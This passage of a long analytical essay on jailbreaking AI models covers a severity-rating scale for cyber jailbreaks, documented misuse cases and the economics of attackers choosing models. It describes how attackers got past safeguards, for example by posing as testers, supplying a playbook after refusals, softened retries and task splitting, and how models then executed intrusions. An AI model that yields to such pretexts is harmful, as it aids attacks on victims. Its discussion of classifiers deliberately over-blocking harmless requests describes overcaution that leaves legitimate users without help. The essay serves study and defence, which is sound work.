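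Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security and a former Microsoft security expert, reviewed the report at Anthropic's request (Fortune, 2026) and reached a similar conclusion. Moussouris told Axios that the researchers had found vulnerabilities by asking the kind of question that defenders normally ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings. Moussouris argued that security staff need AI models to answer such questions if defenders are to keep up with attackers.

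This is good evidence that the outputs in the report were not dangerous in themselves, but weaker evidence about the technique. A jailbreak that reveals easy vulnerabilities in one codebase might reveal difficult ones in another, even if Haiku can find the easy ones. The decisive test would use the technique on code whose flaws only a Mythos-class model can find. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no unique Mythos-level abilities, but its published comparison covers only the vulnerabilities that Amazon reported. The comparison also omits how much guidance the weaker models received, and knowing which file contains a flaw makes it easier to find.

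Anthropic's own account changed in one respect. On June 12 it described a demonstration that identified "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities". On June 30 it added that the model had also written exploit code in one case. The company was still reviewing the evidence when it wrote the first statement, and it found that every other model tested could write the same code. But exploit code is closer to an attack than a list of flaws is, and the first statement did not mention it.

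### The safety margin

Anthropic also argued that the technique had barely reached the uses the company's safeguards were meant to prevent. The classifiers have to sort cybersecurity requests that look alike but range from routine maintenance to crime. In a post after the model's return, Anthropic divided these requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
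|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, theft of data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, finding flaws that other models can't find | Block until Anthropic can restrict access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
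| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, fixing simple or known flaws | Allow, apart from occasional mistakes |

Some dangerous requests look innocent, so Anthropic sets its classifier's threshold low enough to block any request that doesn't look very clearly safe. This deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, and Anthropic calls these the safety margin. For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin larger than in any earlier launch, knowing that the extra false positives would frustrate users.

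Anthropic uses the margin to describe how far a jailbreak gets. A minor jailbreak gets an answer to a request inside the margin, or sometimes to an ambiguous request, but does not elicit the core harmful behaviour. A narrow harmful jailbreak elicits one part of that behaviour, and a universal jailbreak elicits it broadly. Anthropic considers all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by June 30 to be minor. On this view, the Amazon researchers had defeated a classifier, but only where Anthropic had set it to be stricter than necessary.

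The idea is sensible, and it explains why "someone jailbroke the model" is too little information to act on. It is harder to apply to the Amazon report, because the researchers' prompts produced both exploit development, which is in the list's high-risk category, and secure coding, which is in the benign one. Anthropic can call the exploit harmless because weaker models could write it, but then the classification depends on what other companies' models can do as well as on the user's request.

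Requests to find flaws in code are also hard to classify. Asking a model to check some code is benign if the flaws are already known, low-risk if other models could find them, and high-risk if only Fable 5 could. The wording may be identical in all three cases, and the user and the classifier may be unable to determine which case applies until the model has examined the code. A classifier that reads the answer as the model writes it has more information, but it still has to judge how hard the flaw was to find.

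### The new classifier and its cost

Anthropic worked with the government to train an improved classifier for the behaviour described in the Amazon report. It blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in a very small fraction of cases the model may still provide information, but too little to help an attacker.

A persistent attacker would probably still get through occasionally, so the value of the fix depends on whether Anthropic is right that those successes reveal little. The 99% figure also applies only to the technique as reported. The new classifier may do worse against untested variations, just as OpenAI's 2023 patch for GPT-3.5 was much weaker against prompts with typing errors.

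The safeguards as a whole have some outside support. Anthropic reports that researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new versions and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Resilient Cyber says CAISI also independently verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic's announcement does not claim this. Fable 5 also held up in the tests reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published four weeks after the model returned.

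The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gave no figure, but even a small increase affects many people because harmless requests vastly outnumber malicious ones. Suppose one coding request in 100,000 uses the technique with bad intent, and the new classifier wrongly blocks an extra 0.5% of the others. It would block about 500 more harmless requests for each malicious one. When Resilient Cyber's author used Fable 5 to look for research on jailbreaks, the classifier wrongly intervened and Opus 4.8 took over.

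That handover makes a mistake less serious than a flat refusal would. It may also limit the value of the fix, because Opus 4.8 was among the models that could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit. A user who tries the Amazon technique now may get much the same help from this weaker model, unless its own safeguards intervene. Blocking the technique on Fable 5 protects against the possibility that it would have worked on harder targets, which Anthropic's comparison did not rule out.

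### The draft severity scale

Anthropic blamed part of the trouble on the lack of a shared measure of jailbreak severity. There was no agreed way for developers to decide which jailbreaks to fix first, or for governments to decide when to intervene. In early July, Anthropic published a draft scale for cybersecurity, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). It modeled the scale on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the software industry uses to rate flaws from 0 to 10.

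The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below. To find the level, a reviewer scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Widely available tools can do the same | Expert-level output, or a large saving of time for experts |
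| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack the technique works on | One vulnerability | Many different offensive tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to get from the technique to a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | Already public |

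If the capability gain is zero, the reviewer rates the jailbreak CJS-0, however broad, easy or famous it is. Otherwise the total gives a provisional level, which reviewers may raise but not lower. They might raise it if the jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, if the developer cannot fix the weakness soon, or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with others.

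Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives examples from both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4, while a jailbreak that produces an example of a common database attack, like those in many tutorials, rates CJS-0.

Anthropic does not explain why zero gain needs a special rule, but the arithmetic suggests a reason. Suppose that the risk from a jailbreak is the product of four factors, one for each axis:

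R = G × B × E × D.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, log R = log G + log B + log E + log D, so adding scores makes sense if each extra point multiplies the risk. But a score of 0 on a logarithmic scale stands for a factor of 1, whereas a jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing new has a G of 0, which makes the whole product zero. No ordinary score on the first axis could cancel high scores on the other three, and the rule deals with this case separately.

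Adding scores can still give odd results when capability gain is just above zero. Suppose each axis runs from 0 to 4, as capability gain does. A well-known trick that helps slightly with many tasks could score 1 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 13, while a secret, laborious jailbreak that gives experts a devastating attack on a single target could score 4 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 4. Reviewers can raise a level partly to handle cases like the second, but the result then depends on their judgment, and they may disagree.

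### Log4Shell at two dates

Capability gain depends on what else is available, so the same jailbreak can have different ratings at different times. Anthropic illustrates this with a hypothetical example in which a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021.

In December 2021, when Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could find the Log4Shell flaw, the jailbreak would have helped an attacker a great deal. Today every vulnerability scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same answer from the same model gives an attacker no advantage, and the rating falls to CJS-0.

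If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right, the rule would end the scoring of the Amazon report at the first axis, even though the prompts were simple. A government that accepted the scale would have had little reason to act on the outputs alone. Anthropic would therefore probably have won the dispute under the standard it wrote. That is a reason to examine the standard carefully, although comparing a risk with the available alternatives is reasonable.

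With a moving baseline, jailbreaks of better-defended models get lower severity ratings whenever another company releases a capable model with weak safeguards. The lower ratings correctly measure what one more jailbreak adds, but they don't mean the world is safer. A developer's ratings could improve while attackers gain access to more powerful tools from another company.

A rating also needs a date and a list of the tools the reviewer compared the jailbreak with. A reviewer will overestimate what an attacker gains from the jailbreak if they leave out a rival model, and underestimate it if they count what a rival model can do without checking whether its safeguards would let an attacker do it.

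### How the scale counts effort

Two of the four axes concern human effort, and on both, more effort means lower severity. Discoverability covers the work of finding or obtaining the technique. Ease of weaponization covers the skill, prompting and retries needed to turn the technique into an attack once the attacker has it. A jailbreak that took an expert weeks to devise and takes a skilled person an afternoon to use scores low on both.

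Anthropic keeps prompting skill separate from the knowledge of hacking that an attacker needs. A person could be excellent at prompting and know nothing about computer security, or the reverse. The hacking knowledge needed affects capability gain. If a jailbroken model produces 50 supposed vulnerabilities and only an expert can tell which three are real, the expert still supplies the judgement the model was supposed to replace, so the gain is lower.

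Scoring effort twice is defensible because attackers pay the two costs differently. Let d be the time needed to discover a technique and w the time needed for each use. If people share the technique and use it n times, the average time per use is

d/n + w.

The UK AI Security Institute's expert spent seven hours on Model B. If each use of the technique then takes ten minutes, the first attack takes a little over seven hours, but 100 attacks average about 14 minutes each, because the discovery time is spread across all of them while the time per use stays the same. A low discoverability score therefore describes a temporary state, which can end as soon as somebody posts the technique.

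The institute's hours and Anthropic's bounties mostly inform the discoverability score. They are much less informative about ease of weaponization, because a technique can take months to discover and then work on the first try. Automated attackers could change both scores. Anthropic counts human effort, so a technique that needs 1,000 retries should be scored as more severe once a program can retry it with little human effort.

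The secrecy rule is right to treat a privately reported jailbreak as less urgent than one on a public forum, because private reporting keeps it away from criminals. But if the company also uses the score to decide what to fix first, someone who reports privately may wait longer for a fix than someone who publishes. Gleave, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, describes a related imbalance from experience at FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models before release. Developers listen, but they dispute how severe a finding is, set their own timetable for fixing it and do not guarantee that they will act. A common scale could help outside researchers argue for urgency, provided the company isn't the only one applying it.

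Anthropic has promised to start deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class, and to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. It also opened a HackerOne program for reporting possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5.

### Criticism and adoption

Resilient Cyber welcomed the draft but warned that the software industry had spent two decades learning the limits of CVSS. A CVSS score describes how bad a flaw could be in theory, but not whether anyone is exploiting it or whether attackers can reach the affected machine. The newsletter cites research that found that choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. It also notes that the US cybersecurity agency CISA has replaced deadlines based on CVSS scores with a method that considers more of the circumstances.

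Anthropic's draft has an equivalent gap because it does not account for how a model is deployed. A jailbreak that makes a customer service chatbot say something embarrassing might make an agent with access to a company's servers shut them down. The four axes describe the technique and what it gets from the model, so each organisation would have to work out the consequences for its own systems. Resilient Cyber expects most not to do this, because most never did it with CVSS.

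According to the newsletter, better safeguards will probably not make such a scale unnecessary. It cites a June 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible hostile prompt. The proof does not show how long a person would need to find a prompt that gets through or how much that prompt would yield, and a severity score depends on estimates of both.

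Another objection came from Resilient Cyber, which argued that companies should not control the scale by which others judge their products, and proposed moving the work to an independent body. It preferred OWASP, a software security non-profit that is developing its own scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The author discloses being a founding member of that project.

0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* weighs how many models and vendors a technique affects, whereas breadth in Anthropic's draft means the number of targets and tasks. A technique that works on ten companies' models but helps with only one task would look serious under 0DIN's measure and narrow under Anthropic's. Organisations using different scales could therefore rank the same two jailbreaks in opposite orders.

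Anthropic worked with Amazon, Microsoft and Google from the start, so the company whose report led to the suspension also helped draft the response. By November a larger group, the Frontier Model Forum, had also proposed a CVSS-style rating for jailbreaks, as Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*. It grades them by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match three of Anthropic's four axes.

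The forum is an industry-supported non-profit. Its executive director, Meserole (2026), told a congressional subcommittee in June that its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its involvement brings in OpenAI and Meta, which makes competing scales less likely among the largest American developers. The objection about ownership remains, because the forum's members also build the models. A shared scale would have given Anthropic and the Commerce Department common terms in June, but they would still have needed someone they both trusted to decide how much the jailbreak added to what attackers could already do.

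## Jailbreaking by criminals and state hackers

Criminals and government hackers jailbreak models to get help with something else, such as stealing data. Some left records of what they typed, and developers and security firms have described other attackers. Few of them seem to have searched for jailbreaks as patiently as bounty hunters do, partly because many had an easier way to get what they wanted.

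### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected suspicious activity in Claude Code, its programming agent. The company concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the agent to try to break into about thirty organisations, and had succeeded with a few. Anthropic made the case public that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

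The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. The attackers got past Claude's safeguards by posing as a security firm doing defensive tests, and Claude then carried out 80 to 90% of the operation on its own. Anthropic did not report how many attempts the attackers needed before the pretext worked.

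Anthropic banned the accounts, notified the affected organisations, shared its findings with government agencies and added classifiers to catch similar misuse, according to The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack*. But outsiders could verify little of the story. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) notes that independent researchers disputed it because Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces (such as server addresses) that let others recognise the same attacker.

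### The Mexican government breach

An attack on Mexican government agencies that began in December 2025 is better documented. Gambit Security, an Israeli startup, found one attacker's conversations with Claude exposed online while looking for traces of active hackers. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports that the hacker took 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records, and apparently wanted as many government employees' identities as possible. Gambit does not think a foreign government was involved.

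Claude refused at first. At one point it called instructions to delete logs a red flag, because honest security testers document what they do. The hacker then stopped arguing and supplied a detailed written playbook, which later sessions reused automatically. According to the security company SOCRadar, it took roughly 40 minutes to get from refusal to live execution.

The UK AI Security Institute's expert needed far longer to break Model B, but the hacker did not need a universal jailbreak and was not asking about biology, one of the most heavily defended subjects.

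Check Point Research counts 1,088 prompts in 34 sessions, which led Claude to execute 5,317 commands. Most of those prompts must have been instructions for the break-in rather than jailbreak attempts, although Claude still refused occasionally. The initial 40 minutes spent on the jailbreak average little more than a minute per session, so a safeguard that an attacker has to defeat only once adds very little time to a long campaign.

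Anthropic investigated Gambit's findings and banned the accounts. OpenAI also banned the hacker's accounts and said its tools had refused to comply with attempts to break its rules. But Gambit said ChatGPT had advised the hacker on moving through the networks, and Check Point Research describes an OpenAI model analysing the stolen data. Both sides could be partly right, since a model may refuse an openly criminal request but still process a file whose origin it cannot determine. Check Point Research counts nine compromised agencies, but the national electoral institute said it had found no breach, and the state of Jalisco denied that hackers had got into its networks.

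### Trim's tutorial and product

The actor known as Trim was selling to other criminals. Researchers at the security company Cato Networks followed Trim's posts on a Russian-language cybercrime forum. *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform* (Maor, 2026) recounts that Trim arrived on March 13, 2026 with a free guide to six ways of getting Claude Opus to write malware, and that Trim said the aim was to earn the forum's trust. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) dates the post to March 31.

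On June 21 Trim returned with AI Pentest Checker, which combines jailbroken Claude Opus 4.8 with another company's model and 14 ordinary scanning tools. Trim advertised that it could examine a website and report on it in under ten minutes, offered the first 50 testers free access, and looked for partners to make money from it.

Trim claimed that one technique, retrying a refused request in softer form, works 90% of the time. Nobody has published a test of that figure or of the product, and Trim had an incentive to exaggerate both. It is also unclear from the posts how long Trim spent developing the techniques. Maor reports no action against Trim by Anthropic or the police.

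Maor emphasizes Trim's claim to have adapted a leaked Fable 5 system prompt. A system prompt is the set of hidden instructions that a developer gives a model before the user types anything. Maor calls it the primary mechanism for telling the model what it must never do. That overstates the damage from a leak, because Fable 5 also has safety training and separate classifiers, and reading the instructions disables neither. Trim was in any case running Opus 4.8. Fable 5 was offline for everyone on June 21, nine days into its suspension.

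### Attackers who barely search

The security research group Cisco Talos collected logs of prompts that attackers had left on computers running AI coding tools. Most of the time, the attackers simply claimed to have permission and the model complied. Talos found no sophisticated encoding or trickery. Many security testers truthfully claim to have permission, and a model has no way to check whether the claim is true.

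One of the logs does contain a long struggle with refusals. An attacker with little understanding of programming, who seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions, was building a tool to knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic. The model began to object as the purpose became clear, and it kept objecting while the attacker repeatedly insisted that the devices were virtual machines. By then it had already provided the basic tool. Another attacker in the study met a refusal, switched to an uncensored model and completed the task without an argument.

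These logs come from people who failed to protect them, so they may overrepresent careless attackers. But they are still some evidence that criminal jailbreaking doesn't depend mainly on ingenuity, since attackers don't need to search for a better method if a false claim of ownership is enough.

### Substitutes for searching

An attacker whose request is refused can buy access through someone else's account. Trim's guide pointed readers to a reseller offering Claude API keys for $4. An API key is a code that lets software use a model at the key owner's expense. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a French-speaking hacktivist who ran a month-long campaign against European political parties and media using only stolen keys, and got into at least 14 of 42 targets. Trend Micro's *One Man, One AI, One Fake Persona* describes a Russian-speaking fraudster who used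 a jailbroken Gemini and switched between stolen keys.

A stolen key hides the attacker's identity and makes a ban less of a setback, but it does not make the model more likely to comply. Attackers who need a jailbreak can buy a product with one built in. Check Point Research describes one such product, EvilTokens, a phishing service whose customers never see the jailbreak and need no knowledge of AI. The operators sent the riskiest writing to open-weight models and reserved an OpenAI model for translating stolen emails, a task that looks harmless to a company monitoring its traffic. The service kept running after researchers exposed it.

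Copying is cheaper still. Members of Trim's forum confirmed the techniques and extended them, much as hobbyists do with shared prompts.

An attacker who splits a harmful task into smaller parts may not need a jailbreak. Anthropic describes an Iranian actor who used free accounts across 16 organisations to develop malware and phishing pages aimed at people inside Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but its safeguards were less consistent when the actor divided the work into smaller sessions. A group in Yemen split up its work on rocket guidance software in the same way, and Claude's safeguards blocked many but not all of its requests. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and asked Claude within hours why it had failed.

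Each piece of a divided task may be a request that the model ought to answer. The nine-in-ten refusal rate is therefore a poor measure of how much malware the Iranian actor built. Making the model stricter about each message would mostly burden ordinary programmers, so the developer has to recognise the project by looking at the separate requests together.

The remaining option is to use a model with weaker safeguards. In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (November 2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre described a rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were using agentic offensive frameworks, which direct AI agents through a hacking operation. Security testers originally designed this software for their own work. The agency attributed much of the fall in attackers' costs to these frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers"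 (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

The agency said the attacks exploited no new weaknesses and the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. The tools' advantages were speed, thoroughness and low cost. For this kind of work, a criminal gains little by spending days trying to get past the safeguards of the best model available. Some underground buyers do not get the model they pay for. Anthropic found a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that sold customers discounted "Claude" access, secretly sent their requests to a different model and stole their login details.

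### Whether harder jailbreaks deter attackers

These alternatives limit what a safeguard can achieve. Let G be the value an attacker expects from an operation with the best guarded model, O the value with the best unguarded alternative, and c the cost of a jailbreak. The attacker will pay for the jailbreak only if c is less than G − O, and will otherwise use the alternative. The safeguard therefore costs the attacker

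min(c, G − O),

the smaller of the two amounts.

Suppose G is $10,000, O is $7,000 and a jailbreak costs $1,000. The attacker buys the jailbreak and is $1,000 worse off than without the safeguards. If open models improve until O is $9,500, the attacker switches to an open model and is only $500 worse off. The developer sees less misuse of its product, even though crime has become more profitable. Making the jailbreak ten times as expensive would then change nothing, because the attacker no longer uses the guarded model.

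The difference between G and O is close to "capability gain" in Anthropic's draft severity scale, and it varies with the task. Lawfare cites an independent evaluation in which Kimi 2.5, an open-weight Chinese model, was competitive with leading American models on structured cybersecurity tasks but worse at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Strong safeguards should therefore matter most against people looking for unknown flaws, and least against people who send phishing emails or try stolen passwords.

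Some attackers value the best models highly. One Russian-speaking extortionist in Anthropic's report attacked about thirty AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, all of which failed.

Some evidence also suggests that attackers avoid the best-defended models. Anthropic's report on activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 includes only one case of misuse of Fable or Mythos models, which involved distillation (training another model on their answers). In June 2026, the security company ZeroFox found a Telegram user claiming to have jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8 and nearly every other major model, but it found no Telegram offers of jailbreaks for Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

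This is weak evidence of deterrence. Fable 5 was available to the public for less than a quarter of the period that Anthropic's report covers. Sellers had only three days between its launch and its suspension to find a jailbreak that customers could use, and the Telegram post appeared the day before the launch. Attackers may also have used Fable 5 without Anthropic noticing.

### Detection by account monitoring

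Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It gave each account a risk score based on the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed, and how much harm resulted or could have resulted. The threat part of the score reflects the user's apparent intent, technical skill and attempts to avoid detection, so a person who keeps disguising a refused request can look more dangerous with every try. This gives criminals another reason to split the task or go elsewhere.

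Banning an account does little to stop an attacker who has others. One operator in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news. Anthropic banned them, expected the operator to open more, and built detectors for the habits the accounts shared. Stolen API keys make monitoring harder because the attacker's traffic is mixed with the legitimate owner's. Anthropic also depends on outside tips, and found a Kenyan propaganda campaign after OpenAI warned it about suspicious activity.

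Several Iranian propagandists used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to get around Anthropic's block on their country, but then repeatedly told Claude where they worked.

A ban cannot take back what the model has already produced. By the time Anthropic caught the group in Yemen, the group had built a simulation toolkit that works without Claude.

### The attackers nobody noticed

Every operation in Check Point Research's digest came to light through the attacker's security mistakes or the AI provider's monitoring, rather than the victims' own defences. An attacker who avoids such mistakes and runs an open model on a private server may leave no evidence that the attack was AI-assisted. The law firm Mishcon de Reya argues that Anthropic's data cover only its own models and so probably understate what the most capable attackers are doing.

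The organisations that publish these cases also choose which ones to publish. Anthropic says its examples are the most notable and novel, not typical. Gambit released its findings on the day it announced $61 million in funding, and Cato Networks sells protection against the kind of attack it described. This doesn't make the cases false, and Gambit had the attacker's own conversations. But because the cases are selected, counting them cannot show how common malicious jailbreaking is or which company's models criminals prefer.

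People who gave up are also missing from the evidence. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) lists restricted access and high costs among the barriers that have kept criminals from adopting AI, but nobody has counted how many stopped after a refusal. Developers could partly fill this gap by reporting how many accounts make an openly malicious request, how many try again after a refusal, and how many of those succeed. They still couldn't tell whether a criminal who stopped had abandoned the crime or downloaded another model.

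## Whether the effort makes jailbreaking a distinct practice

Criminals, bounty hunters and hobbyists jailbreak models for different reasons, but many of them work the same way. They have a goal that a publicly available AI system refuses to help with, and they try repeatedly to get its help, using its replies to guide further attempts. This describes a distinct practice only if it excludes activities that merely look similar.

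Inie and colleagues included a similar condition in their own definition when they called the activity "limit-seeking". One of their interviewees explained that ordinary prompt engineering gets a model to do what the user wants, while an attack gets it to do something that the user wants and its creators do not. A refusal is the usual sign that the creators object. The definition tested here drops two of Inie and colleagues' other conditions. It does not require good intentions, because a thief can do exactly what a hobbyist does. It also does not require an "alchemist mindset", a readiness to mix ingredients without a theory of why they work, because people can also attack a model methodically.

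### Activities that look similar

A person who rewords a harmless request after a mistaken refusal meets every part of the definition. A nurse might ask about a lethal dose, be refused, and then explain that the question is about keeping a patient safe. Like a jailbreaker, the nurse is trying again in response to a reply. Better defences can make this more common. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from a Washington think tank, notes that developers facing strong attacks often have to overcorrect and block harmless requests too.

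The definition could exclude the nurse by covering only people who hide their real request, since the nurse tells the model more about it. But the attackers whose logs Cisco Talos collected typed much the same sentences as honest security testers, and only the truth of the sentences differed. Some jailbreaks, such as asking for an answer in code, contain no falsehood. Inie and colleagues also found that there was often no clear line between intended and adversarial use.

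Authorised red teaming also fits, since the only difference is permission. OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* offers invited researchers $50,000, up from $25,000, for a universal jailbreak of its biology safeguards. The words "in public use" would exclude tests before a model's release, which seems arbitrary because a tester who attacks a model does the same work the day before launch as the day after.

Social engineering, which means tricking people into giving away information or access, resembles jailbreaking in its methods. In *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar compare an attack on a chatbot to a thief who talks through a closed door and fools somebody inside into revealing a secret. The two differ after a failed attempt. A suspicious employee remembers the caller and may warn colleagues, but a jailbreaker can open a new chat, where the same model has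 no memory of the last attempt. The jailbreaker can therefore test many versions of a story from effectively the same starting point, and a version that works may also work for everyone else who uses the model.

The search for software flaws is also repeatable in this way, and Inie and colleagues place jailbreaking in the same tradition as early iPhone hacking and the hobby of defeating copy protection on games. People who look for flaws send a program an unexpected input, observe what happens and adjust. Jailbreaking differs in two ways. First, a programmer can often specify exactly what software should do and write a patch to make it do so, but a model only approximates the line between acceptable and forbidden requests from its training data. CNAS concludes that some of that line will always be exploitable. Second, jailbreaking needs no code. Inie and colleagues call it the first form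 of computer hacking that people can do in natural language, and say that most readers can judge the results. Most readers can judge a rude poem, but when the output is a chemical synthesis, most can tell only that the model complied, not whether the synthesis is correct.

### Jailbreaking as a game

*Hacc-Man* (Valentim, Falk and Inie, 2024) describes an arcade machine for jailbreaking, with a joystick and a 1980s-style cabinet. Players choose one of six chatbot opponents. They might, for example, have to get a children's storyteller to swear, persuade a car dealer to give away a car or trick a city council assistant into revealing the mayor's home address. The opponents run on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Google's Gemma 1.1. Players have unlimited attempts, can switch opponents at any time and can press a help button to read the chatbot's hidden instructions. The game compares each reply with a stored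 list of solutions and announces a win automatically.

Hacc-Man players pursue a goal that the model refuses, and they revise their attempts in light of its replies. The game is also online for anyone to play, so it is literally in public use. However, it has no operator who would prefer the players to fail. Valentim and colleagues cast the player as an intruder, but they want players to win, partly because they expect success to make people more confident in dealing with language models.

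The designers also set the goals. A player who gives up after five minutes may just have wanted to try another machine, so the time players spend is weak evidence of how hard they would work for an answer they needed. Assigned goals may also change the methods players use. Inie and colleagues raise this possibility about HackAPrompt, a competition in which the goal was nearly always to make the model print one fixed phrase.

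Even so, the game isolates the part of jailbreaking that is hardest to observe elsewhere. Valentim and colleagues regard jailbreaking as a new kind of creative problem solving, in which people must produce many different ideas and judge which ones are working. They plan to record both failed and successful attempts and to measure how many ideas players have, how much the ideas vary and how often players get stuck on one. Their paper describes the design but reports no results from players. If the data support their view, the search for a jailbreak involves a distinct psychology, whether the person is a criminal, a tester or someone playing at an arcade.

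### What persistence adds

The best argument for treating the search for jailbreaks as a distinct practice is that stopping it requires additional defences. A user can get a dangerous or offensive answer from an ordinary question without wanting it, and the developer can reduce such accidents by improving the model's usual behaviour. That may do little against someone who looks for unusual inputs because the usual ones fail, so the developer also needs measures such as monitoring accounts and patching known techniques.

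Persistence is also evidence of intent. Kilovaty (2024), in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*, argues that the wording of some prompts shows that the user meant to get around a restriction, as when a request ends in a string of symbols that researchers designed to manipulate the model. Repeated attempts can show the same intent even when the wording is ordinary, because after several clear refusals a person knows that the system is supposed to decline and is choosing to continue anyway.

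Repeated attempts are strong evidence that somebody wants to get past the refusal, but much weaker evidence that they want to hurt anyone. Suppose that one in 1,000 people who are refused a certain request has a harmful purpose, and that such people are 20 times as likely as the others to make ten attempts. Among those who make ten attempts, the odds of a harmful purpose are 20 to 999, or about 2%. For a request that attracts more people with harmful purposes, so that they are one in ten of those refused, the figure is 69%. A developer therefore has to consider both the request and the number of attempts.

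A long search also shows what somebody can make a model do, rather than what the model usually does. That difference matters in the New York Times' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Albert and colleagues, OpenAI said in a 2024 filing that the newspaper had "hacked" ChatGPT with deceptive prompts that broke its terms of use. Even if that is true, text that a model reproduces in response to such prompts can still be evidence of what it learned from, though it would be poor evidence of how often an ordinary customer sees such text.

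### Four objections

The effort a jailbreak takes depends on the target model. CNAS reports that the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours. The institute also built a single-turn jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer agentic tasks within days. The same experts with the same aim would have needed minutes against many models from 2023. If effort defined jailbreaking, whether they counted as jailbreakers or ordinary users would depend on the developer's safeguards.

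Defining jailbreaking by how people search, rather than by how long they take, mostly settles whether effort makes it a distinct practice. Someone who is ready to read the reply and try again is already searching, even if the first attempt works. However, a log with only one attempt can't show whether the person was ready to try again. The hours spent are still worth recording, but they measure the searcher and the safeguards together.

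Copying is a bigger problem for the definition, because a person who pastes somebody else's prompt may get a forbidden answer without any search. One solution is to separate finding a jailbreak from using one. CNAS's proposed severity assessment leaves room for this distinction by including "diffusion", or how many people can obtain or reproduce a technique, which ranges from a single sophisticated team to anyone who can find a prompt online. The definition then covers only the finding, along with any repairs that a copier has to make when the prompt stops working. This leaves out many jailbreaks, since one successful search can lead to thousands by people who did not search.

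Programs can also search for jailbreaks by trial and error. Inie and colleagues limited their definition to manual work because they were interested in people, which is a good reason to study manual work but doesn't show that automated search is a different kind of activity. A better reason for the distinction is that persistence is weaker evidence of intent when it is automated. A person who types 40 versions of a request has decided to continue each time, while someone who sets a program to make 1,000 attempts may have decided only once. That person's choice of goal is still evidence of intent, but the length of the search adds little. As a way of finding jailbreaks, though, manual search is one version of a more general method, and the word "person" in the definition matters because of what the search reveals about the searcher.

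The last objection is that a permitted search and a forbidden one can leave identical logs. A bounty hunter and a would-be poisoner might send the same messages in the same order. This rules out treating jailbreaking as a kind of wrongdoing, but it can still be a kind of activity, because both people are doing the same thing and differ in their purpose and whether anybody allowed it.

### Permission as the dividing line

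Permission might therefore seem a better dividing line than effort. Developers first set what is permitted through their terms of use. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) found that leading companies' terms prohibited independent research into most of the sensitive flaws in their models, and that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. The team also warned, based on their own experience and conversations with colleagues, that uncertainty about the consequences gives researchers an incentive to study milder attacks instead of more dangerous ones.

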